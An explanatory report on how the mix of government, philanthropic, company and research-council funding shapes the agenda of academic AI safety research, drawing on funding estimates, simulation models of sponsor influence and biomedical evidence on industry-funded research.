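# How the mix of funders shapes the agenda of academic AI safety research

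## Who pays for academic AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can do harm and how people can prevent it. Universities do part of this work, alongside independent nonprofits, a few government institutes and frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A university group usually has to raise its research money from outside, and in this field the money comes from governments, philanthropies and frontier companies. The funder mix is the share that each of these contributes. The research agenda is how the field divides its effort among problems, which can be measured in people, money or papers. It is hard to judge whether the mix shapes the agenda without knowing who pays whom and on what terms.

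### What the field covers

Singapore convened researchers, companies and officials in May 2026 to agree on a list of research priorities. The result, by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides the field into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control of systems after deployment, and societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that get through. Researchers more often describe their work by topic:

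- Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. One problem is the chatbot that affirms a user's harmful beliefs.
- Interpretability research looks for the reasons behind a system's output. An example in the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* is a project to find out which features of a résumé raise its score in a ranking algorithm.
- Evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do. An "uplift study" tests how much a model adds to the abilities of someone who wants to build a weapon.
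- Robustness research aims at systems that keep working on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, such as a web page with hidden instructions for the AI agent reading it.
- Deployment-stage research examines how systems behave, and what harm they do, once people use them. A trial of a chatbot's effects on mental health belongs here.
- Governance research deals with rules and institutions, for instance how companies should report serious incidents.

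The boundaries of AI safety research aren't fixed. The 2025 edition of the Singapore list had no separate heading for societal resilience, and Casper and colleagues added one because incidents kept happening despite efforts to prevent them. People also disagree about whether work on fairness and privacy counts as safety.

Two estimates of a funder's spending on AI safety can differ by more than a factor of ten and both be right, if they count different kinds of work. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropy in the field, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which covers things like training programmes and events. The news site Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, counted only technical alignment and oversight projects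 and put the philanthropy's 2024 figure at about $12 million in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

### How a university group gets its money

Outside support comes in five common forms, which differ in how much say they leave the researcher.

| Form | What comes with it | Who picks the topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project grant | A research plan, a budget, reports to the funder | The researcher proposes, often in answer to a call that names topics; the funder chooses among the proposals |
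| Gift | At most a broad purpose | The researcher, although the donor chose the researcher |
| Fellowship | A salary or stipend for one person | The fellow, usually with a supervisor and within a field the funder has set |
| Contract | Agreed deliverables and deadlines | The sponsor, or the two sides in negotiation |
| In-kind support | Computing credits, model access, data or staff time in place of money | The researcher, within what those resources make possible |

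American universities' main administrative distinction is between gifts and all other funding. Boston University's *Gift or Sponsored Agreement?* defines a gift as an unconditional and irrevocable transfer. A sponsored agreement commits the university to a specific line of inquiry, and usually to milestones, formal financial reports and the return of unspent money. If a project fails, a professor funded by a gift can generally move to another question, but one funded by a sponsored agreement is still committed to the original.

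The word "gift" on an award doesn't guarantee that the researcher chose the subject. Boston University accepts as a gift money for "Research of Professor Smith", which leaves the topic open, but it may also accept money for one named project. Some sponsors also take a substantial part in the work itself, under what the University of Oregon's *Treatment of Gifts and Sponsored Projects at UO* defines as a cooperative agreement.

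In-kind support is the hardest form of funding to classify. A company that offers researchers free use of its model may set no conditions on what they ask, but the offer makes it cheaper to study that model and doesn't help with, for example, a study of hospital patients.

### The funders

Government safety institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI and support research on its risks. For academics outside the United States, the UK AI Security Institute matters most. It is part of DSIT, the British science and technology department, which reports that the institute has tested more than 30 models and has over 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with two federal research agencies on AI Forge, a grant programme for universities. Canada's institute has put C$1 million into the British institute's grants, according to BetaKit's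 *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

Among the philanthropies, Coefficient Giving mainly spends money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy advises other large donors on where to give. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, focuses on academic research. The OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify because it is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in a frontier AI company. These descriptions follow Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an ongoing digest from a platform that also makes grants.

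The frontier companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, fund their own safety teams. They also give outside researchers computing power, model access and some money, including through a joint fund of just over $10 million that appears to be winding down.

Another source of money is the research councils, which fund university science in general. People who count AI safety funding tend to forget them. In the United States, the main one for computer science is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) calls "a major source of federal support for U.S. university research". Britain has UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which receives £8.8 billion in the DSIT allocations for 2025–26, compared with £66 million for the AI Security Institute.

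### How much money there is

There are no official statistics on funding for AI safety research. Rough estimates for 2023 were that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million, company safety teams cost about $32 million and academia contributed about $11 million. People still quote these estimates, but they are too old to describe current funding.

The best current substitute is the table in Manifund's bulletin, compiled from grant lists, job advertisements, private communications and, where those are lacking, guesses. As of 1 November 2026, its rows add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Some funders give through others, so a little of the money is counted twice, though Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture. Two of the thirteen funders have no 2025 figure.

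The total for even the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is uncertain. Manifund adds up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists to get $409 million for 2025, while Coefficient Giving puts its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding commitments for that year at $351 million. The public lists are incomplete, and in November 2026 they still lacked a $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving had announced in July. Pledges may also be much larger than actual payments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include AI resilience. Manifund expects the foundation to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, and the foundation had not published a list of those grants by November.

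Government funding is smaller, at least the part labelled "safety" or "security". DSIT plans £60 million a year for the AI Security Institute until 2029–30, after £66 million (roughly $88 million) in 2025–26. These sums cover the whole institute, including the staff who test models, so the amount it gives out in grants must be lower. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a separate British funder of high-risk research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

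*A genealogy of AI safety*, a July 2026 dataset of events and grants, shows that several governments entered a field that had depended heavily on one donor. Its claim that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023" does not hold up against the funders' own totals. The dataset contains about $335 million in itemised grants from all funders for 2024 through mid-2026, while Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025. The largest government item in the dataset is $159 million for the British institute, which pays for state employees as well as outside research.

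It also credits the NSF with just $20 million, this time undercounting government funding. The Federation of American Scientists took a random sample of 500 award abstracts from the NSF's computing directorate, 100 for each year from 2018 to 2022, and sorted them by hand. After discarding those unrelated to AI, it estimated that 10–15% of the AI money went to "trustworthy AI". The NSF was then spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research, so that share would be roughly $80–120 million a year. Programmes devoted to the subject accounted for only about $20 million of annual spending, so most of the money came through ordinary computer science grants that a list of AI safety funders would miss.

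That estimate is rough. It applies one directorate's share to the whole agency's AI budget, and the sorting involved a lot of judgement. It also predates most of the current interest in large language models. The estimate uses a broad definition of safety research. Robustness received about 6% of the AI money and interpretability about 2%, with fairness and privacy making up the rest of the estimate. A definition limited to research on the dangers of very advanced AI would exclude most of this work.

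Not even a rough estimate is available for Britain. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, according to a government announcement reposted by UKPOL, with no separate figure for safety. If safety received the same share of this money as in America, which is far from certain, it would get £40–60 million a year, about as much as the AI Security Institute's entire budget.

Companies publish no comparable spending figures, so headcounts have to serve as a substitute. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 90 technical safety staff across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, out of some 600 full-time equivalents worldwide. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. The guesses are probably low, since the post lists 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, half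 the number in the department's later accounts. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) also had to rely on a rough staffing estimate.

There is some evidence on the companies' payments to outside academics, but it covers AI research in general. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) tracks industry funding in papers at leading AI conferences. The share of papers with such funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, and public and nonprofit bodies remained the main funders. This count misses most computing credits and model access. That is a serious gap for safety research, where access to a company's model may be more useful to a group than a grant.

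### What reaches universities

None of these sums separates out the money that goes to universities, and no public total exists. The available figures suggest that most of the growth in philanthropic funding has gone to organisations outside universities. The $160 million grant missing from Coefficient Giving's public lists went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Coefficient Giving also reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, both independent organisations. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, raised over $30 million in 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the companies' joint fund, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The philanthropic programme most clearly aimed at academics, run by Schmidt Sciences, spread about $10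 million over 27 projects.

Universities look more substantial by headcount. The university groups in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* add up to about 130 people, a little over a fifth of the technical total and more than the four companies combined. The list includes only groups that its author recognised as safety groups, so it leaves out a machine learning professor with one doctoral student working on robustness.

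Together, this evidence makes it quite plausible that research councils are the biggest funders of university work on safety broadly defined, and that philanthropies matter far more for alignment in the narrow sense. Nobody can confirm this from the existing databases. *Announcing Trace* introduced the most ambitious of them, Manifund's Trace, in August 2026, when it held $2.8 billion in grants. By November it held $3.5 billion, but its compilers keep adding old grants as well as new ones, so the increase doesn't measure growth in giving. Manifund warns that AI software assigned most of the topic labels and that some totals are guesses. Trace's compilers don't collect research council awards, and the only government body among its listed sources is the UK AI Security Institute, so a funder mix computed from Trace would show almost no state money.

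Funding is also an uneven measure of the agenda, because topics differ so much in cost. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost up to hundreds of thousands. The lower figure presumably leaves out salaries. At those prices, a funder who split $1 million evenly could get 500 computational papers and two or three studies of people.

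## What it means for a funder to steer research

A funder steers research when its money or conditions lead academics to study something they would not otherwise have studied. A grant list alone cannot measure this, because it records what happened but not what would have happened without the funder. If a philanthropy pays for forty interpretability projects, its steering is the difference between the interpretability research that now exists and the research that would exist without the philanthropy, which could be anything from forty projects to none.

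A funder may not be steering research at all if it only selects people who already work on the problems it prefers. Under redirection, a researcher changes problems because someone offers money for the new one. An award notice looks the same in both cases.

A company can steer research without funding it, by controlling which data academics can use. Social media companies used to give academics data on what users shared, but very little on what the platforms' algorithms showed them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that this pushed researchers towards studying users' behaviour and away from studying the platforms' design.

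Steering differs from outcome bias, in which funding affects a study's results or conclusions. Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise and obesity shows how steering can occur without outcome bias. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) reports that the scientists who raised the alarm about this research worried that good work on exercise would shift the blame for obesity from soda to sedentary living. They did not say the research was inaccurate. *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility* (Bravo and Elliott) also separates bias in individual studies from the effects of funding on the agenda of a whole literature. Checking a study's statistics may expose a biased result, but it won't reveal that related studies went unfunded.

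A lopsided agenda can mislead people even if every study is right. O'Connor and Freeborn illustrate this with sneezing, which could come from a cold or from pollen. Someone who is sneezing and learns that the pollen count is high should become less confident that they have a cold. Similarly, someone who knows that obesity is common and hears a lot of sound evidence about exercise can rationally blame sugar less.

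### When steering is distortion

Steering can be good. Suppose hardly anyone studies how hospital staff respond to wrong advice from an AI system, because the studies are slow and expensive. If a funder offers to pay for them and ten groups start work, the funder has steered those groups, and most people would probably call the result an improvement.

Funders distort research when they steer it away from the problems that matter most by some stated standard. People who complain of distortion often don't state their standard, and plausible standards conflict. One could rank problems by how much harm a dollar of research would prevent, or by what the people exposed to the harm want investigated. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) uses something closer to a standard of intellectual diversity, valuing an agenda spread over thousands of researchers who follow their own curiosity, because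 they make discoveries that no plan could have anticipated. By that standard, a big programme on a single neglected danger could be a distortion, while someone ranking problems by prevented harm would call it a correction.

Researchers' curiosity is also an awkward baseline for judging how much a funder steers research, because their interests already reflect fashion, the preferences of hiring committees and the cost of different kinds of study. By most other standards, a field that no funder steers will probably produce too many cheap computational papers and too few careful studies of people.

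### A worked example

Imagine a field of 100 researchers, of whom 70 study problem X and 30 study problem Y. A funder that prefers Y makes 20 grants for work on it. The effect depends on who receives them:

| What happens | On X | On Y | Y's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 grants go to people already on Y | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| 10 go to people already on Y, 10 to people who leave X | 60 | 40 | 40% |
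| 10 go to people already on Y, 10 to newcomers to the field | 70 | 40 | 36% |
| As in the row above, but a research council moves 8 of its own grants from Y to X | 78 | 32 | 29% |

The bottom row shows displacement, where one funder's money frees or drives out another's, so the total changes less than the grants suggest. The research council sees that Y has a rich new funder and offers its own money for X instead, and eight researchers move to X to take it. Y ends up with a slightly smaller share than it had at the start, although the new funder can still truthfully report 20 grants for Y.

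The table assumes that nothing would have changed without the grants, which is often wrong. Suppose 10 of the 30 people on Y were about to leave for X because their money had run out. Without grants, the field would have gone to 80/20. Grants that hold it at 70/30 have kept 10 people on Y, even though a before-and-after comparison shows no change. Or suppose 10 people on X were going to switch to Y anyway because it had become fashionable. Then the grants did not cause the move from 70/30 to 60/40. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison group, such as similar researchers who narrowly missed a grant.

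The result also depends on whether one counts people or papers. If all 20 grants go to people already working on Y and let each of them write twice as many papers, Y still has 30% of the researchers, but its share of the papers rises from 30% to 42%.

### How a sponsor can shift a field without corrupting anyone

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) model a sponsor that influences research mainly by increasing the output of researchers who already suit it. They started from a medical disaster. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

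Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. When Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled Winkle's contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after receiving the companies' money, but the money helped such researchers publish a lot and become influential. The quick measure became the default, even among people without company funding. A large randomised trial then found that the drugs greatly increased patients' odds of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

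Holman and Bruner blame a combination of existing disagreement about methods, a career system that rewards output, and a sponsor able to choose whom it funds. Their simulation puts these together:

1. Twenty researchers compare treatments A and B. A is really better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for B, but the researchers don't know this.
2. In each round, every researcher runs trials of whichever treatment they currently think is better. Without funding, they run between 50 and 100 trials each. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of colleagues in their network.
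3. Each researcher has a fixed method that shifts the success rates they observe. By chance, some methods make B look better than it is.
4. The sponsor sells B. It funds everyone whose method flatters B by more than a set threshold, and the funded researchers run extra trials in every round (20 or 100 in the main simulations).
5. There is a 2% chance in each round that someone leaves. Their replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who runs more trials.

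A grant can keep affecting research after its recipient leaves because newcomers copy existing researchers' methods in step 5. If everyone runs 75 trials, each remaining researcher has about a 5% chance of passing on their method to the next newcomer. Funding an extra 100 trials for one of them raises that person's chance to about 11%.

The researchers in the simulation have fixed methods and update their beliefs honestly, so a sponsor cannot corrupt any of them. Even so, a modest amount of sponsorship makes the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more sponsorship lowers the chance further. The sponsor has no effect if all the researchers use the same method, because it then has no differences to select among.

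Adding a public funder doesn't necessarily reduce bias. In Holman and Bruner's model, a public funder that supported the most productive researchers made the bias worse, because company-funded trials also helped researchers qualify for public money. The public funder helped only when it ignored company-funded work in judging productivity.

This model is about research methods, so applying it to research agendas takes an extra step. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) does this with a historical case. The tobacco industry's research body supported Wilhelm Hueper, who had convincing evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer. His methods were sound, and the industry supported his work for its topic, because another cause of lung cancer made it easier to obscure the role of cigarettes.

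In the example of the 100 researchers, suppose again that the 20 grants double the output of 20 people already working on Y. If newcomers choose supervisors in proportion to output and take up their topics, 42% of newcomers will join Y instead of 30%. As older researchers retire, the field shifts towards Y even though no one has switched topics. Selecting people who already work on Y in one year can therefore steer the field over a generation, and a study that follows grant recipients for only a few years would miss this effect.

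The model applies to a real field only to the extent that funding produces output, the sponsor can recognise suitable people in advance, and newcomers take up the same kind of work as their supervisors. The third assumption may be weak in AI safety, where the systems under study change so quickly that a student's topic can be out of date before the thesis is finished.

### Influence through sharing results

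A sponsor can also influence what people believe without paying for any research. In the main simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. Policy makers run no experiments and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that happen to favour the old treatment. In many runs, the scientists become more than 99% confident of the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the opposite.

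The propagandist relies on small studies. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will, by chance, show it working in fewer than half the patients. With 1,000 patients per study, less than 0.1% will. Policy makers are also harder to fool if they listen to more of the scientists.

No one steers research in this model, which assumes that the propagandist has no effect on the scientists and that policy makers take all the evidence they receive at face value. The model is still relevant to measuring a funder's influence, because a funder that pays for newsletters, prizes and conferences may change which research officials notice while academics go on studying the same things. A count of papers by topic would not detect this. Funding favourable research and sharing it also work well together, since a sponsor that has funded more of it has more to share.

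### Who chooses the project

The researchers in both simulations never change direction for money. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers a way to think about the cost of getting them to change. It treats a university as a binding promise that scientists may choose their own projects. A company can't credibly promise this, because its owner can always overrule the staff later.

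In the simplest version, a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability *p* and then yields a product worth *V*, or an alternative that yields nothing. After looking at the problem, the scientist prefers the practical approach with probability *α*. Scientists who are free to choose will work for a basic wage *R*. Having to take the approach they like less costs them *z*, so a company that always insists on the practical one must add (1 − *α*)*z* to the wage. The expected payoffs are:

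- University: *αpV* − *R*
- Company: *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

The company does better when *pV* is greater than *z*. Near the end of a long project, few steps remain before the payoff, so it is worth paying to keep everyone on task. Early on, many uncertain steps remain and the expected value of success is small, so it is cheaper to let scientists follow their interests.

A research grant falls between these extremes. Aghion and colleagues consider a bonus for academics who do practical work, which some scientists dislike mildly and others strongly. A bonus large enough to persuade those with a mild dislike raises the chance of practical work from *α* to *α* + (1 − *α*)*ω*, where *ω* is the chance that the dislike is mild. If *α* is 0.5 and *ω* is 0.4, the chance rises from 50% to 70%. A bonus large enough to persuade those with a strong dislike is never worthwhile, because employing them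 in a company and telling them what to do costs no more.

If grants work like these bonuses, a call for proposals on a new topic will mostly select people who already like the topic and redirect a few who were nearly indifferent. A funder that needs a particular question answered would do better to hire staff, which may partly explain why frontier companies and the UK AI Security Institute employ so many researchers.

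The model probably understates how easy academics are to steer. Its university scientists receive a wage and can then study what they like, whereas a real research group has to raise money for students and computing. The right to choose a topic is worth less to a professor who can't pay anyone to work on it. Funding terms may matter too. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) mentions control rights and intellectual property as conditions that could influence researchers' decisions when public and private funding interact.

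Some scientists value their freedom highly. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates, based on job offers to new biology PhDs, that jobs with less freedom pay roughly 20–30% more. They think this understates the value of freedom because the data leave out people who would refuse a company job at any salary.

### The argument and its weak points

The case that the funder mix shapes the agenda of academic AI safety research has four premises:

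1. Governments, philanthropies and companies want academics to study different problems.
2. Their money changes what academics study.
3. The effects don't cancel out, and the funders make their decisions independently enough for the mix to matter.
4. The sums are large enough to move the field.

If all four are true, a change in the funders' shares will change the agenda.

Government, philanthropy and industry may be the wrong categories to compare, because funders in the same category can want opposite things. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research on the link between dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on the link between sugar and heart disease. AI safety also has so few large funders that an apparent difference between categories may just be a difference between organisations. Coefficient Giving is so dominant that a claim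 about what philanthropy wants is mostly a claim about Coefficient Giving. The argument that the mix of funders shapes research could still hold, but it would have to be about particular funders, and it couldn't predict what a new philanthropy would do.

Funding may not change what academics study, because funders may mostly find willing people while the rest describe their existing work in new words. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European Union and US health programmes, using project descriptions and the resulting papers. It finds that strategic funding clearly reshaped the funded projects but had more moderate effects on the published research. A researcher who wants to change topic also has to learn a new literature and new methods, which can cost more than a typical grant covers.

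Some evidence suggests that researchers change topics when their funding is at risk. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studies American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before relations between the countries worsened. Afterwards, they had trouble getting grants and tended to change topics. Those who changed lost less federal funding than those who did not. This looks like redirection, although the scientists who switched may already have been better at raising money. They were also responding to a threat to their existing funding, and an offer of new money for a new topic might have a weaker effect.

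The third premise can fail in two opposite ways. Funders might push research in different directions with similar force, as the sugar and egg interests did, or one might leave a topic as another enters it. Their effects would cancel completely only if their preferences were opposed and their budgets matched, so partial cancellation seems more likely. Alternatively, funders might all push research in the same direction. If a research council rewards the output that a company has paid for, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, the council's grants partly reflect the company's choices. Replacing some company money with council money would then change the mix of funders but have little effect on the agenda. A concentration index measures how few funders supply most of the money, but it doesn't capture whether they copy one another.

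Grants to academics may be too small to matter compared with everything else that shapes the field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies' internal research budgets are far larger than those of even the best-funded academic labs. The cost of equipment can also change a field without any funder asking for a particular topic. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It estimates that after deep learning took off in 2012, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have, while universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap partly to unequal access to computing power.

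Academics' professional incentives might also outweigh the influence of funding. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender called on philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to industry. Victor Kumar replied in the comments that most work on AI ethics is already critical of AI, and that professional and social incentives distort the subject more than company money does, and in the opposite direction. Callender answered that industry-funded work can have a large effect even when it is in the minority. Public and nonprofit sources provided most of the money for the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, he argued, and the industry's strategy still worked.

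Callender's example concerns what the public and legislators came to believe, so it only indirectly supports a claim about what academics study. A better reply to the objection about size is that most academic spending is hard to redirect. The university pays a professor's salary whatever the topic, and it has already built the laboratory. A grant that pays for one doctoral student is tiny compared with a frontier company's budget, but it may determine half of the research in a group of two.

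## Evidence from biomedicine on funders and research topics

The best-known finding about research sponsorship is that medical studies paid for by a company tend to favour the company's product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers about studies of drugs and medical devices. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, so if half of the other studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

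This is evidence of outcome bias. Lundh and colleagues compared the results of existing studies, so their review can't show whether company money led anyone to test a drug when they would otherwise have studied diet. Outcome bias and the choice of topic do overlap on a small scale, because a company can choose a question that is likely to produce a favorable result. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites an overview of clinical trials in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. None of those comparisons could show that a rival's drug is better. This may be partly why standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the bias that Lundh and colleagues found.

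### What companies pay for

The University of Sydney (2018) announced a scoping review, with Alice Fabbri as lead author, that mapped existing research on sponsors and agendas. It found 36 articles. Nineteen examined research topics by sponsor and showed that companies favour work on products, processes and activities that can be sold. Seven analysed companies' internal documents, and ten used surveys or interviews. Lisa Bero, another of the reviewers, later summed up the evidence at a workshop, saying that sponsors' agendas rarely align with public health (National Academies, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023). That is a claim of distortion with an explicit standard, public health.

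None of these designs separates selection from redirection well. The 19 studies of topics each look at a single point in time, so they can't show whether any researchers changed topics.

Internal documents are more useful for establishing motive. In the 1980s, the tobacco industry paid for general research on indoor air quality to divert attention from passive smoking. The findings were then presented to legislators to support the industry's position that other substances in indoor air did more harm. Lawsuits in the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages of tobacco company documents, which historians can use to study this strategy. Such records are strong evidence that a company wanted academics to study particular problems, but weaker evidence that the academics changed what they studied.

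The clearest numbers on topics come from research funded by food companies. In a study cited by Akl and Khamis, Fabbri and colleagues searched the websites of ten large food and drink companies for research projects on human health led by a named academic. Only Coca-Cola and Mars gave enough detail, which left 37 projects that had produced 204 papers. About 40% of the papers dealt with physical activity, and about 10% with highly processed foods.

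Those two companies paid for very different research. Subtracting the Mars papers from the totals gives the following split:

| Sponsor | Papers | On physical activity | On nutrients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coca-Cola | 180 | 82 (46%) | 22 (12%) |
| Mars | 24 | 1 (4%) | 23 (96%) |
| Both | 204 | 83 (41%) | 45 (22%) |

The Mars projects came from the company's centre for research on cocoa and health, so their emphasis on nutrients is unsurprising. The 40% figure therefore describes Coca-Cola more than the food industry as a whole.

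Roughly one paper in ten was about how people do research. In one of these, researchers assessed published reviews on sugary drinks and health and concluded that the reviewers had used systematic methods too little. Such criticism may be fair, but a drinks company has an obvious reason to fund it.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the agenda was skewed without data on how much of the obesity and heart disease research done without company money is about exercise. The study also doesn't separate selection from redirection. Coca-Cola could have produced the same numbers by funding scientists who already studied exercise. The papers appeared most often in a sports medicine journal, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, make a much stronger claim,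 that Coca-Cola's sponsorship reshaped an entire field, to the exclusion of research on nutrition. A count of the papers Coca-Cola funded can't support this claim because it leaves out the rest of the field.

### Comparisons that found no skew

Some studies do include research without company money. In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero sorted 121 cohort studies of nutrition and obesity, which follow groups of people over time, by topic and funder. A companion paper by Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues did the same for randomised trials. Neither paper found a statistically significant difference in topics between funders, although two-thirds of the trials with food industry funding tested changes to nutrients rather than whole foods or diets.

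The companies may have had no effect on topics, or the samples may have included too few published articles that acknowledged food industry money to reveal one. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (Grundy, Imahori and colleagues, 2023) cites the paper on trials as showing that company-sponsored trials were more likely to focus on nutrients, but doesn't mention that the difference wasn't significant.

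Researchers disagree similarly about universities' commercial ties in general. Some have found that working with companies pulls academic agendas towards commercial needs, while others have argued that commercialisation caused no significant skew. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on*, object that both camps rely on case studies or on asking people, and that researchers may not notice what influences them. The objection is fair, but it also weakens the surveys that did find an influence. Selection would easily explain the absence of a skew, because if companies approach professors whose work they already like, a department can take a lot of company money and go on studying the same things.

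Testoni and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by analysing text. They extracted the most frequent phrases from 95,415 papers published between 1999 and 2018 in the 30 biomedical journals with the highest impact factors, and grouped the phrases by subject. They also mapped which institutions most often published together.

- About 40% of the frequent phrases concerned molecular and cell biology, 15% cancer and 8% cardiovascular disease.
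- Pathogens and environmental causes of disease each accounted for 1% or less.
- Five large drug companies appeared on the map of leading institutions in each decade. Their links to other institutions rose from 15 in the first decade to 32 in the second.

Testoni and colleagues conclude that drug companies help set the agenda. The data fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a field in which public funders prefer molecular biology and companies follow the academics. The analysis uses data on authors' employers, not on who paid for the work, so it can't detect steering by funders, let alone separate selection from redirection. Six of the 30 journals specialise in cancer, which must account for some of cancer's prominence.

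### What researchers say about their own choices

*University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues, 1986) reported a survey of more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 major American universities. Biotechnology researchers with industry support were much more likely than their colleagues to say that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. They also published, patented and earned more.

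Industry funding was not assigned at random, so the survey doesn't separate selection from redirection. A biologist who already wants to develop a drug will consider commercial value when choosing a topic and will also look for a company to work with. That biologist would report a commercial influence whether or not the funding had changed anything. Still, the survey does record researchers saying that commerce affected their choice of topic. The higher publication rates are also the kind of link between sponsorship and output that Holman and Bruner's simulation depends on.

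Interviews give a better picture of how a relationship with a funder develops. Mitchell and McCambridge (2021), in *The ‘snowball effect’*, interviewed seven researchers who had taken alcohol industry money early in their careers, between about 1970 and 2010. The researchers had mostly approached the industry themselves, when they found other money for young scientists hard to get. Several said their doctoral supervisor had introduced them. The grants were fairly small, and all seven said the funders never interfered with the research.

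The seven researchers went on to gain more money and contacts. Five later took advisory roles with industry bodies, typically on the committees that decided which proposals to fund. All seven also won grants from governments or charities. One said that later work for a funder outside the industry "came directly from that grant", referring to the early industry grant. In Holman and Bruner's model, company money also helped researchers qualify for public money.

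These careers seem to have begun with selection, since the researchers arrived with their own proposals. Their later work is harder to classify, and the sample of seven people who stayed in the field for decades excludes those who left. Mitchell and McCambridge leave the effect on research agendas for future work. The wider literature on alcohol has the same gap. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* (McCambridge and Mialon, 2018) reviewed 161 publications in which researchers discussed the industry's role, and found a great deal of concern but few dedicated studies.

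Funders probably did steer the choice of topic in one alcohol study. Five alcohol companies provided about two-thirds of the money for a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking protects the heart. It seems very unlikely that anyone would have started a trial of that size on that question without them. A review by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later found that the design was biased, and the trial ended in 2018.

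### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The NIH is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. It pays for many projects that scientists propose on their own initiative, but it also issues calls that reserve money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers uses these calls, worth roughly $2–3 million each, to find out whether money changes what scientists study. He separates how a grant affects the person who wins it from what it takes to make someone apply, two questions that the studies of companies combine.

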